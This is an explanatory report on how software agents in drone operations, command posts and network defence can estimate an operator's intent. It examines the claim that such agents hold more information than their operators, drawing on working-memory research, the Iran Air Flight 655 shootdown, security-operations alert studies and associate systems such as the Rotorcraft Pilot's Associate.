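# Estimating operator intent when software agents hold more information than the operator: command and control, unmanned systems and network defence

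## What intent estimation is and where the claim about better-informed agents comes from

Intent estimation means inferring a person's goals and priorities from their actions, their messages and the situation. Engineers want software agents to do this so that the agents can help without waiting for detailed instructions. An agent here is software that senses its environment, chooses actions and carries them out on someone's behalf. The operator is the person who directs the system, such as a drone pilot, a staff officer or a network defender.

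In the 1980s, researchers began building associate systems, initially intended for pilots. These assistants infer an operator's goals and plans from a hand-built graph, then offer or take supporting actions. Schneider's (2020) doctoral dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, lists later demonstrations in helicopters, command and control, and cyber defence.

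Schneider is concerned with crews who work alongside several narrow agents at once. Instructing the agents in full takes a lot of work, because the operator has to work out what each one should do, put that into a message and send it. Human teams under time pressure avoid much of this work because their members anticipate one another. Agents might do the same if they had a usable estimate of what the operator wants. Schneider thinks this estimate is the main thing they lack, because they probably hold at least as much information about the environment as the operator does.

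### Three settings

A staff officer in a command post is coordinating several ground units and has to redirect one company because a bridge on its route is impassable. Software can read every unit's position, fuel state and road map and produce workable detours in seconds. It cannot determine from those data whether the company should arrive late by a covered road or on time by an exposed one.

The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, faces a similar choice. The pilot and a sensor operator already manage an autopilot, an automatic route planner, a sensor tracker and a health monitor. Suppose they are watching a compound when a new airspace restriction cuts across their flight path. The route planner can find several legal alternatives, but the best one depends on whether the pilot currently cares more about keeping an unbroken view of the compound or saving fuel.

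In network defence, an analyst notices that a server has begun sending data to an unfamiliar address. Monitoring agents can read traffic from every machine on the network, far more than the analyst can. The analyst may want to disconnect the server at once to protect the data, or leave it running for an hour to learn how the intruder got in and keep a service available. An agent that automatically blocks the connection makes that choice for the analyst and may get it wrong.

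### What intent is

The usual starting point is the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise their activity over time and with one another (Bratman, 1987). Schneider's working definition comes from a later chapter by Bratman, which describes intentions as "relatively stable pro-attitudes that function as inputs to further practical reasoning". A pro-attitude is any favourable stance towards an outcome or an action, such as wanting or valuing it. Stability separates an intention from a passing desire. A pilot may want both to go home and to finish the job, but once she has decided to keep watching the compound, she stops reopening that question and starts to work out how much fuel that will take, which altitude to hold and who will relieve her.

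Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned this account into a formal specification for artificial agents, built around the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Such commitment makes intent worth estimating, because an observer who has worked out what someone is committed to can predict more than their next movement, and the prediction stays useful for a while.

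Everyday usage is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention begins with three forms: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. Some computer systems are designed mainly for the last of these, detecting whether a movement was purposeful. Schneider assumes that a trained operator at a control station always acts on purpose, so he needs to find out the operator's purpose and priorities. Intent here therefore means what a person is committed to achieving and the priorities by which they want to achieve it.

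*Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes the army's version of intent, known as the commander's intent. This is a short written statement in a mission order that gives the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that count as success. It is meant to let subordinates depart from the plan when the plan fails and still serve the commander's aim.

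Even people find this difficult. Holder recounts a field experiment by Lawrence Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders, including a statement of intent, and company commanders planned from them. The company commanders then received reports of a changed situation. In one, an obstacle prevented the company from completing its assigned mission but left the higher objective within reach. In the other, the company had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, and six of those matches were poor. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference. The company commanders had a written statement of intent and shared a doctrine with the battalion commanders, so expectations should be modest for an agent that has to infer intent from button presses and flight data.

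### Estimating intent and applying it

Intent estimation produces a description of what the operator wants, and intent application uses that description to choose what an agent does. For example, an estimator infers that the pilot now values time over the target more than speed, and the autopilot applies that estimate by slowing the aircraft to save fuel.

Schneider finds both steps in research on child development, along with an earlier step in which the observer decides whether an action carries any information about a goal. Infants follow the head movements of an adult who can see. Once they understand that a blindfold blocks sight, they are less likely to follow a blindfolded adult's head movements, because they have grasped that these no longer indicate what the adult is looking at.

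Engineers have a practical reason to separate estimating intent from responding to it. If every agent estimated the operator's intent itself, a crew could face a different interpretation from each one, shaped by that agent's designer. Schneider's dissertation therefore gives the job to a single intent agent, which publishes its estimate to the others. The designers of the autopilot or the route planner then decide how their own agent should respond. *Operationalized Intent for Communication in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider and Miller, 2018) introduced the approach, and the dissertation uses the same name for it.

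The two steps can also fail separately. An autopilot may receive a correct estimate and still slow down too much, while a wrong estimate does no harm to an agent that has only one course of action. An estimator's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a crew. Schneider measured only accuracy and left the comparison of teams with and without intent-aware agents to future work.

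### Why, what and how

Intent has parts that change at different speeds. Schneider separates them with an example in which an aircraft has to watch a target.

*Why* intent is the purpose of the mission, here the surveillance itself. It is fairly stable, and changes usually come from outside the crew, for instance from a commander. *What* intent consists of the tasks that serve the purpose: finding the target, identifying it positively, setting up a surveillance pattern, keeping the target in view and reporting on it. The crew moves through these tasks quickly. *How* intent is the set of priorities that govern how the crew carries out these tasks, including the choice of sensor, distance, altitude and airspeed. Schneider writes that experienced operators always answer "it depends" when asked how to do any of these tasks.

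The crew's choice of speed, height and distance depends on the adversary. If the adversary can detect the aircraft, the crew might fly fast, because speed makes the aircraft more manoeuvrable and more likely to survive, and choose a height and distance that capture enough detail in a single pass. Against a weaker adversary, the crew might fly slowly to save fuel and observe for longer, staying just far enough away that people on the ground are unlikely to see or hear the aircraft. The purpose and the list of tasks are the same in both cases, so an autopilot given only the purpose and the current task would have no basis for choosing between the two speeds.

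Earlier writers, such as the engineer Jens Rasmussen, had used the same three words differently. In Rasmussen's hierarchies, an analyst picks one level as the *what*, then finds the *why* one level up and the *how* one level down, so *how* means the smaller steps or the equipment that achieve a goal. Schneider's *how* is guidance that smaller steps don't supply, and he places it in ranked priorities, which he calls quality goals, and in limits on the agent's behaviour. For example, "establish positive identification" is a step towards surveillance, but it doesn't specify the altitude. *Intent integration for human-agent teaming* (Schneider, Miller and colleagues, 2022) kept the division into why, what and how.

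Other researchers divide intent differently. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which one operator works with a drone and a ground robot to find survivors. The paper classes trade-offs between objectives as *what* intent and reserves *how* for physical control, such as steering and braking. In its sample mission, the operator meets dangerous debris and decides to favour stability over speed, which is *what* intent in this scheme but *how* intent in Schneider's. A report that a system infers "what intent" may therefore include or exclude the operator's priorities, and the reader has to check which. Prem Maben and colleagues are still developing their Bayesian method for inferring intent. From here on, this report uses *how* in Schneider's sense.

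Some evidence from human teams suggests that priorities are worth communicating. Holder describes an experiment by Jennifer Winner and colleagues, who compared statements of commander's intent that named particular courses of action with statements that gave priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing among them. Stating priorities led to better shared interpretation and more adaptable teams. Existing software has mostly focused on *what* a person is doing or will do next, and 19 of the 21 entries in Schneider's survey of intent-estimation systems involve estimating this. Where *how* appears at all, it is usually mixed in with the tasks.

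### The operator's intent and the adversary's

Military and security writers also use "intent" for what an opponent is planning, and much of the software that recognises intent in network traffic looks for attackers. This report is about a different problem, estimating the intent of one's own operator.

An operator has no reason to mislead the agent. Schneider assumes that operators are trained, motivated and earnest, and that they want the agents to succeed. They can also check the estimate and correct it. An attacker is outside the team, will not answer questions and may act to disguise the real goal. Nine of the 21 entries in Schneider's survey concern people outside the team, though most of these are bystanders or other drivers who are not trying to deceive anyone. Good results with cooperative pilots do not show that an estimator could detect deception, and an estimator built to detect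 intruders may too readily classify its own user's actions as suspicious.

In practice, an adversary's intent and an operator's intent can bear on the same decision. A network analyst's decision to leave a compromised server running rests partly on a guess about what the intruder wants. For the agent assisting the analyst, that guess is information about the environment, while the intent it has to estimate is the analyst's preference for watching the intruder over blocking them.

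### The claim that agents hold more information

Schneider's claim relies on the concept of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment. A pilot might hold in mind a newly assigned altitude, the colour of a car and the name of the unit on the radio. Schneider suggests that a list of more than ten priorities would begin to strain working memory. Situation awareness is broader and covers what an operator perceives, understands and expects about the situation. The same pilot perceives that the car has stopped, understands that its passengers are meeting someone, and expects them to drive on. Situation awareness depends on working memory but also on training and experience, from which the pilot has learned what a stopped car is likely to mean.

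The claim appears in the third chapter of Schneider's dissertation and concerns environments with complex and networked information, such as command and control, unmanned systems and network defence. Schneider writes that agents in these environments likely have "at least as much environmental information as the operators", and potentially more than operators "maintain in working memory".

The sentence compares the agent's information with the operator's working memory and with everything the operator knows about the environment. The comparison with working memory is easy to accept, because Schneider's own estimator used 113 features of the simulated flight, refreshed every few seconds, and nobody can hold that many values in mind. But an agent could easily exceed a pilot's working memory and still have less information than the pilot, who can glance at the fuel gauge or recall the morning's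 briefing when it becomes relevant. The comparison with everything the operator knows therefore matters more, and Schneider says only that agents *likely* have at least as much information.

Schneider's wording varies elsewhere. In the opening chapter, he assumes that agents can observe the environment to a degree "commensurate with the operators", or roughly as well as the operators can. In a later chapter, he says that the system is likely to have access to the same data as the operators or more, and gives aviation and nuclear power as examples. That claim is about data, which he notes in the same passage must be processed to become information. For example, a drone's computer may store every frame of video even though no agent on board can tell that the men beside a car are armed.

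The claim is one step in Schneider's argument about what agents lack. Schneider argues that to estimate and apply an operator's intent, an agent has to share the operator's context, which consists of the environment, the operator's condition and the operator's intentions. If the claim is right, agents already have information about the environment. They can assess the operator's condition, such as workload, attention and alertness, through behavioural and physiological measures. They still need the operator's intent in a form relevant to their own tasks.

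This is an argument by elimination, and it works best if the three parts are separable. But Schneider calls them highly interdependent, because an intention lacks specific meaning until one knows the surroundings and the state of the person who has it. Gaps in what the agent knows about the environment therefore affect its estimate of intent. If the pilot has just heard about a radar that the agent has no record of, a sudden increase in speed looks to the agent like impatience.

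Schneider's dissertation assumes this claim in its design and does not test it. Schneider put seven experienced drone operators through three simulated missions, recorded how they ranked their priorities, and measured how closely an algorithm could reproduce the rankings. He did not compare the information available to the algorithm with what the operators knew. The algorithm's data also omitted the status of the aircraft's control link, which failed during one of the missions.

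## Checking what the agent knows and what the operator knows

An agent may have more information than its operator for one decision and less for the next. A route planner can have every fuel figure and airspace boundary but lack the one fact that determines which route the crew should fly. Engineers can check for this with an information audit, in which they list the information needed for each decision and find out who has it.

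### The information audit

The auditor starts with a single decision, such as which detour to fly around a newly closed block of airspace, and asks experienced operators what they would need to know to make it. Schneider gathered this kind of list with goal-directed task analysis, a method that breaks a mission into goals, identifies the decisions under each goal, and then identifies the information behind each decision. He traced that information to data in his simulator that an agent could read. An audit has to cover the operator as well, so the auditor asks three questions about every item:

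1. Is it in the system's data, in a form that software can interpret?
2. Is it on the operator's display?
3. Is it in the operator's mind now?

Only what a program can recognise in stored video counts as system data. An item counts as on the display if the operator can find it there in the time available. It is in the operator's mind if the operator could state it with the screens blank.

The auditor should also note how old and how trustworthy the data are. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) describes software that might defend army networks between 2035 and 2050. Kott expects it to work from a few observations, some wrong and some planted by the enemy.

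In this example, the MQ-9 crew is watching a compound when a new airspace restriction cuts across its path. The answers below are invented, but a real audit would produce the same kinds of items.

| What the choice of detour depends on | In the system's data? | On the display? | In the pilot's mind now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel remaining | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Boundary and start time of the restriction | Yes | Yes | Only if the pilot has noticed it |
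| Range and bearing of every nearby aircraft | Yes | Yes | One or two of them |
| Wind at other altitudes | Yes | Yes, on a page the pilot has to open | No |
| Fuel cost of each legal detour | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the men beside the car are armed | Only as video that no program can interpret | Yes | Yes |
| A ground commander's radio request to keep the back gate in view | No | No | Yes |
| A phone call saying that a relief aircraft will arrive early | No | No | Yes |
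| Whether people in the compound have heard the aircraft | No | No | No, only a guess |

The agent can use five of the nine items, while the pilot has three fully in mind. If the pilot has time to look through the displays, the pilot's total rises to seven. An auditor who counts only what the pilot remembers will therefore conclude that the agent knows more, while one who includes what the pilot can look up will conclude that the pilot does.

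Counting also treats every item as equally important. A stricter test uses sets. Let *N* be the items needed for the decision, *A* the items the agent can interpret, and *P* the items the pilot remembers or can look up in time. The agent has at least as much relevant information as the pilot only if every item in both *P* and *N* is also in *A* (*P* ∩ *N* ⊆ *A*). A single radio call that the agent can't interpret can break this condition. If the ground commander has radioed the pilot to ask for a view of the back gate, a planning agent with perfect fuel figures may still recommend a detour that loses that view.

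### How much an operator can keep in mind

The last column of the table, on what the pilot has in mind, is the hardest to fill in because the answers change from minute to minute, but psychologists have measured the limits within which they change.

George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind. In 2001, Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks (usually written as 4 ± 1), where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, where someone who recognises the groups has to remember only four things instead of twelve digits. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that Cowan's figure applies when experimenters have minimised the help people get from long-term memory and grouping.

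Later experiments suggest that the limit depends more on conditions. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes two studies by Zhijian Chen and Cowan, who compared lists of single words with lists of word pairs participants had already learned. Participants who had to recall the words in strict order did about equally well with eight single words and four pairs, which suggests a limit of eight words. When the experimenters prevented silent rehearsal, participants recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or a pair. A pilot who has to talk on the radio while remembering a new altitude is probably closer to the second case.

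Memory span also depends on the type of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Without rehearsal, items last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Researchers still disagree about how to define the limited resource behind these numbers, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* points out, so an engineer should not design a control station on the assumption that operators can hold exactly four items.

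People also lose track of which item belongs where. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave participants lists of words and tested them on a randomly selected word. Participants made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not appeared. For someone supervising several drones, the likely equivalent is remembering two assigned altitudes correctly but matching each to the wrong aircraft.

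To find out what an operator knows during a task, researchers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions, such as which three aircraft are closest to the drone, then scores the answers against the simulator's record.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviewed 14 earlier reviews, which covered more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT and similar questioning techniques had the most evidence of validity but raised concerns about usability. The evidence for most of the other tools was thin. A crew can't freeze a real mission to answer questions, so some researchers ask them while the simulation continues. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig,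 Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked pilots where particular drones were and timed how quickly their gaze reached the right one as the number of drones rose.

SAGAT covers only part of the audit. The simulator has to hold the correct answer, so the test can find information that the system has and the operator has missed, but not information that the operator has and the system lacks. A poor score also doesn't always mean poor performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

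### Supervising several vehicles

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how long each vehicle can run unattended and how much of the operator's time it then needs. Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it. During those 60 seconds the operator can deal with four other drones, so the upper limit is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention, the limit falls to three. These figures are best cases, because they allow no time for the operator to notice which drone needs help or to remember what it was doing.

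*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) cites an estimate by the engineer Mary Cummings that one person can, in practice, manage around four or five vehicles with a lot of automation. More automation does not always reduce the operator's workload. In an experiment described in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, participants supervised vehicles while software prompted them to consider new plans at three different rates. Rapid prompting could increase their workload and worsen the whole system's performance, especially when operators did not share a view of when to accept a prompt.

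Recent software has cut the work of giving instructions much further. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one typed sentence sends up to five simulated drones to search for an incident such as a house fire. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. They also returned a median of 37 camera frames per mission, which someone would have to check. In the wildfire missions, a median of 57 per cent of the frames showed the fire. The study used no human operators, so it does not show how many missions one person could supervise this way.

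As the number of vehicles grows, the operator has less time to look at each one, so the gap between what the agents know and what the operator knows widens, at least for facts such as each vehicle's position and fuel.

### Alerts in network defence

Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks, face far larger numbers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studies the nine-member centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitoring tool issued more than 115 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. The higher figure is about three alerts every two seconds. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with a successful attack.

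Nobody could read all of these or needed to. From 2020, a router handled some of them automatically by blocking the addresses involved. But the volume of alerts still puts pressure on analysts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners. Twelve agreed that most detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, while four disagreed. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raised an alarm when no security event had occurred. The sample was small and came through the researchers' contacts, so the general direction of the answers matters more than the exact proportions.

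An alert count is also a poor measure of what an agent knows. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules caused analysts much more unnecessary work if they failed to limit repeated alerts or to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rewriting such a rule can remove thousands of alerts without removing any information about the network.

### Three events a second

The same caution applies to Schneider's drone simulator. It logged over 115,000 event notices, which are timestamped records of the aircraft, the displays and the surroundings, during about 10.3 hours of flying. That works out at

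115,000 / (10.3 × 3,600) ≈ 3.1 notices a second.

Many of the notices were routine, so three a second is less overwhelming than it sounds for a pilot who can hold three or four chunks in mind. The simulator logged some types every two seconds. One such stream would produce about 18,500 notices over the 10.3 hours, and six would account for nearly the whole log. Many of these entries would repeat an altitude or a speed that had barely changed.

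Schneider's method of describing positions adds to the apparent volume. His software gave each object's location as a distance and direction from the aircraft, or from the point on the ground that the camera was watching. When the aircraft moved, the entry for every object changed, even if none of the objects had moved, whereas the pilot saw only one symbol crossing a map. Even so, descriptions taken two to four seconds apart differed by only 21 to 22 per cent on average.

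Experts also fit more into each chunk than the participants in most memory experiments, who see unrelated words or colours. A pilot who notices three aircraft circling one above another near an airfield can remember them as a single chunk, a queue to land, which includes their rough positions, their order and what they will probably do next. Chen and Cowan's learned word pairs are much simpler chunks of the same kind.

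Another problem with the comparison is that it sets a flow of data against a store, when for most decisions the pilot only needs to be able to find the right item in time. That depends on knowing when to look, and a pilot who is confident about a fact has little reason to check it, even if the correct figure is a few inches away.

### The altitude of Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing some 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and controls its missiles, recorded its data on tape, so engineers could compare what the system held, second by second, with what the crew said. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives the results.

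The radar detected the airliner just after take-off, 47 nautical miles away, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. About three minutes later, crew members heard over the ship's internal circuits that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings and climbed through 10,000 feet. When it was between 12 and 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed details of aircraft to the command team, began reporting that it was descending. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, and according to the tapes it had climbed continuously since take-off.

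An auditor could answer the first two questions easily. The system's data contained the correct altitude, and the readouts at individual consoles displayed it as a number, although the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. The table above does not cover the answer to the third question, because the coordinator believed a wrong altitude. An audit therefore has to distinguish operators who lack a fact from operators who believe something false.

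General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading from his console. Medical officers whom the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The captain's main adviser on air threats had a console in front of him showing the correct altitude. He passed on the report of a descent without checking it, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The captain did not normally use his own readout, relying instead on his officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, an editorial on the findings, noted that at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly.

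The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He pointed to the unanswered warnings, the gunboat battle, the aircraft's departure from a partly military airfield and the few minutes available. The tapes establish that the crew had the altitude wrong, but not that the captain would have held fire if they had it right.

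The ship's equipment was not right about everything that day. One console briefly showed an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had left the console's search range set around the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. Software that read the console's output and attached the code to the airliner would have repeated the crew's mistake. Crowe added that Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft and that this was left to human judgement.

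The crew had information that the radar could not provide. Commanders had warned of a possible attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. This information was accurate, but it made the false conclusion easier to believe, which shows that knowledge only people have can make a decision worse.

### What only the operator knows

Checking what the agent and the operator each know can also improve a decision, as one experiment shows. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to play the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a preferred plan and a second choice. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions. In each block, the agent's recommendation was wrong three times because its calculations left out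 information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

The blocks differed in how much the agent revealed about its reasoning. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes the three kinds of information in the underlying model: the agent's plan, the logic behind it, and the predicted outcomes with their likelihood. As the agent revealed more, participants performed better and trusted it more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. This makes sense if the participants were looking for a mismatch between what the agent had considered and what they knew.

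The researchers chose the rate of three errors in eight, so it does not indicate how often a real planner would lack a decisive fact. The missions were also separate snapshots, with no effect on one another, as Barnes and colleagues point out. The experiment does show that a planner can work correctly with all the data it has and still recommend the wrong plan, and that an operator who can see the planner's reasons is better able to catch the mistake.

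The facts the agent lacks often come from other people. A commander changes an order by telephone, or a soldier on the ground says over the radio which door matters. Barnes and colleagues describe an agent that sends a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule while the need to see the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to time, or suggest sending a drone instead. The agent can measure the delay, but it may have no way to detect the new urgency.

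Better software would capture some of these facts. An agent that transcribed the crew's radio calls would have a record of the ground commander's request, but it would still have to recognise that an offhand remark from this speaker overrides a written order from the day before. Other facts would still be missing because nobody says them aloud. For example, a pilot may choose a simpler route because he or she knows that the new sensor operator is struggling.

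Network defence offers better evidence of how often such knowledge matters. Many supposed false alarms are what analysts call benign triggers, in which a tool correctly detects what it was designed to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java on a server that the organisation has deliberately not updated because an old program needs that version. Yang and colleagues put 49 per cent of the alerts at the Illinois centre in this category. The network data include the outdated version, but often only the analysts know why the organisation kept it.

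That knowledge takes effort to maintain. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 15 of the 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for interpreting an alert, and one disagreed. An organisation could write down its exceptions and give them to the agent, but it would have to update the record constantly, and analysts may find it hard to put what they know into words.

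In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a true problem, and why. The employees were right in 83 per cent of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Some may have been guessing from experience of which alarms are usually harmless, while others may have recognised a pattern they could not describe. In either case, an auditor who relied on interviews alone would get an incomplete list of what these analysts use to decide.

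Sometimes neither the agent nor the operator has the information. Yang and colleagues found that four of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre during the period of the alert data could not be detected from the network alerts. An agent that read all 115 million of those alerts would have had no sign of the four attacks, though it might have done better if it also had the centre's alerts from individual machines, which the researchers could not see.

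### Which form of the claim survives

Schneider's comparison with working memory works well for anything that the system measures and software can interpret. An agent can keep a current record of every vehicle's position, speed and fuel, while a person can hold only a few chunks of information in mind and may attach them to the wrong vehicle. The agent's advantage is greatest when the operator supervises many vehicles or machines and has no time to look things up.

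The agent does not always have as much information about the environment as the operator has in total. It may for a narrow decision, such as how to keep an aircraft level in a crosswind, where sensors measure every relevant quantity. This is doubtful when the decision depends on orders, conversations or local arrangements. For each decision, an engineer would have to show that the agent can interpret every relevant piece of information that the operator knows or can find.

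This limit is a particular problem for intent estimation because the events that make an operator change priorities, such as a new order or a radio request, may never appear in the agent's data.

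## Choosing what to infer and what the operator should state

When a radio request changes a pilot's priorities and the agent has no record of the request, the pilot can tell the agent about the change, which takes time. Or the agent can infer the change from what the pilot does next, and may get it wrong. Designers face the same choice for every piece of intent an agent needs.

Operators have to spell out more for machines than for people. Wood, Zaientz and colleagues (2004), in *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control*, point out that a commander often gives a human staff only the intent. The staff add what they know of the situation, ask about anything missing and produce a plan. With a robot, the commander has to supply every detail, and do so again whenever the plan changes. In the 1980s McCoy, an engineer at McDonnell Aircraft, argued that software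 should infer intent because fighter pilots have too little time and too much work to keep explaining themselves to it.

### What coordination costs

Schneider separates explicit from implicit coordination. In explicit coordination, one team member sends a message mainly to synchronise the team's actions, as when a drone pilot tells the sensor operator to check that they are approaching a river on the map. In implicit coordination, team members work out what to do from behaviour or messages that had another purpose. For example, when the pilot leans forward and takes manual control, the sensor operator gets the camera ready.

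Explicit coordination puts most of the work on the sender, because the teammate only has to receive and understand the instruction. The sender also has to track how the teammate understands the situation. Schneider cites an incident in which a pilot, while climbing, received clearance to a lower altitude and commanded the autopilot to descend. The autopilot was programmed to hold its vertical speed in that situation, so the aircraft kept climbing and violated its clearance.

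In implicit coordination, the sender communicates only what is critical, and each receiver works out its own part by watching the sender. Between two people, this mostly moves effort from one to the other. When one pilot directs six agents, explicit instructions take the pilot six times the effort of instructing one, and implicit coordination moves much of that effort to software, which can handle it easily. Schneider rates effort only as full, partial or none, and the ratings are his own estimates.

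Part of the time saved comes from sharing information, which does not require inference. Suppose a pilot's priorities change ten times in a mission and the pilot needs eight seconds to explain each change to one agent. Explaining them to six agents takes 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 seconds. If the pilot explains each change once to an intent agent, which passes it on, the total is 80 seconds. Inference can save at most those remaining 80 seconds, so a designer should compare inference with a single shared explanation of each change.

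Human teams use both inference and explicit statements. They rely more on implicit coordination as they get to know each other and the task, and return to explicit messages when their actions are no longer coordinated. In a study by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty that Schneider cites, teams performed better when their leaders had learned to periodically share key parts of their understanding of the situation. Implicit coordination also increased, which suggests that occasional statements make later inference easier.

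### Associate systems

Associate systems rely heavily on inference. One of the first was the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, which could replan a whole mission when it inferred that the pilot's intent had changed. Many associate systems use a plan-goal graph, which the engineer Norman Geddes described in 1989. Below each goal, designers put the plans that could achieve it, and below each plan the smaller goals it requires, down to actions that the software can observe. Some plans are loose collections of steps, while others, known as scripts, have a fixed order.

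To infer intent, the software works upwards from an action. Suppose a helicopter crew is flying to an area it has to reconnoitre:

1. The software records that the pilot has dropped behind a ridge.
2. It checks the active plan, "follow the planned route", which does not include a descent at this point.
3. It searches the graph for other plans that include a descent, and finds "hide from a threat" and "land".
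4. It follows both plans upwards. Hiding serves the goal "survive contact with the enemy", which fits the mission. Nothing in the mission calls for a landing.
5. It checks the crew's next actions. The pilot turns the gun towards some trees and the copilot starts a radio report, which both fit contact with the enemy better than a landing.
6. It makes "survive contact with the enemy" an active goal and brings up a map of known threats.

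Some systems attach probabilities to the links so that the software can compare rival explanations. If no path leads from an action to a plausible goal, the operator may have made a mistake or have a purpose that the designers did not foresee, and the graph alone cannot show which.

The US Army took this approach further in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million programme for a future attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes how the software kept a network of the tasks the crew could perform, with conditions that started and ended each one. If the sensors detected an unexpected enemy, the software started a task named "actions on contact", which could include evasive flying, a sensor scan and a report.

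The sensors could not detect small-arms fire, however, so the crew might know about an attack that the system had not detected. The software therefore compared the crew's manoeuvres, weapon movements and radio use with a stored template. If they matched, it inferred that the crew was responding to an enemy and rearranged the displays, for example by replacing navigation symbols with threat symbols.

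Each pilot also had four small buttons that displayed the inferred mission context and the most important current task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate. The pilot could press a button to replace a wrong inference.

Eight pilots, in four crews, tested the system in a simulator in 1998. Each crew flew two full missions with the associate and two with the same advanced equipment but no associate, as well as shorter scenarios. The pilots rated how often the software recognised "actions on contact". The rating was 4.15 out of 5, where 4 meant "frequently", for times when it should have done so, and 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for times when the pilots meant to continue past the threat. Average workload on a 0 to 100 questionnaire was 46 with the associate and 57 without it. The pilots could turn off any of the automatic display functions, but all eight left them on throughout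 the full missions.

These results are encouraging, but the test of inference was narrow. The software inferred only one task, and the accuracy figures are based on the pilots' impressions. The drop in workload reflects the whole associate, including its planners and its merging of sensor data. Miller also lists deliberate attacks as a case where the software needed to distinguish intentions better. A crew that has chosen to attack does many of the same things as one that has met an enemy by surprise.

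Engineers have since applied the approach outside the cockpit. Geddes and Norbou Buchler's Warfighter Associate (2012), which supports command posts, picks out combat events from sources such as staff chat rooms and uses a model of each role's work, based on military doctrine, to decide who needs the information. Huber and Marvel (2016) described the Cyber Fighter Associate, which supports network defenders' decisions. Schneider lists it among the few systems that estimate both *what* and *how* intent, and puts it at the easier end of his survey, with most of the aviation associates towards the harder end. He cites both systems as research demonstrations. They show that the design can be adapted to these settings but give little indication of how accurately it infers intent there.

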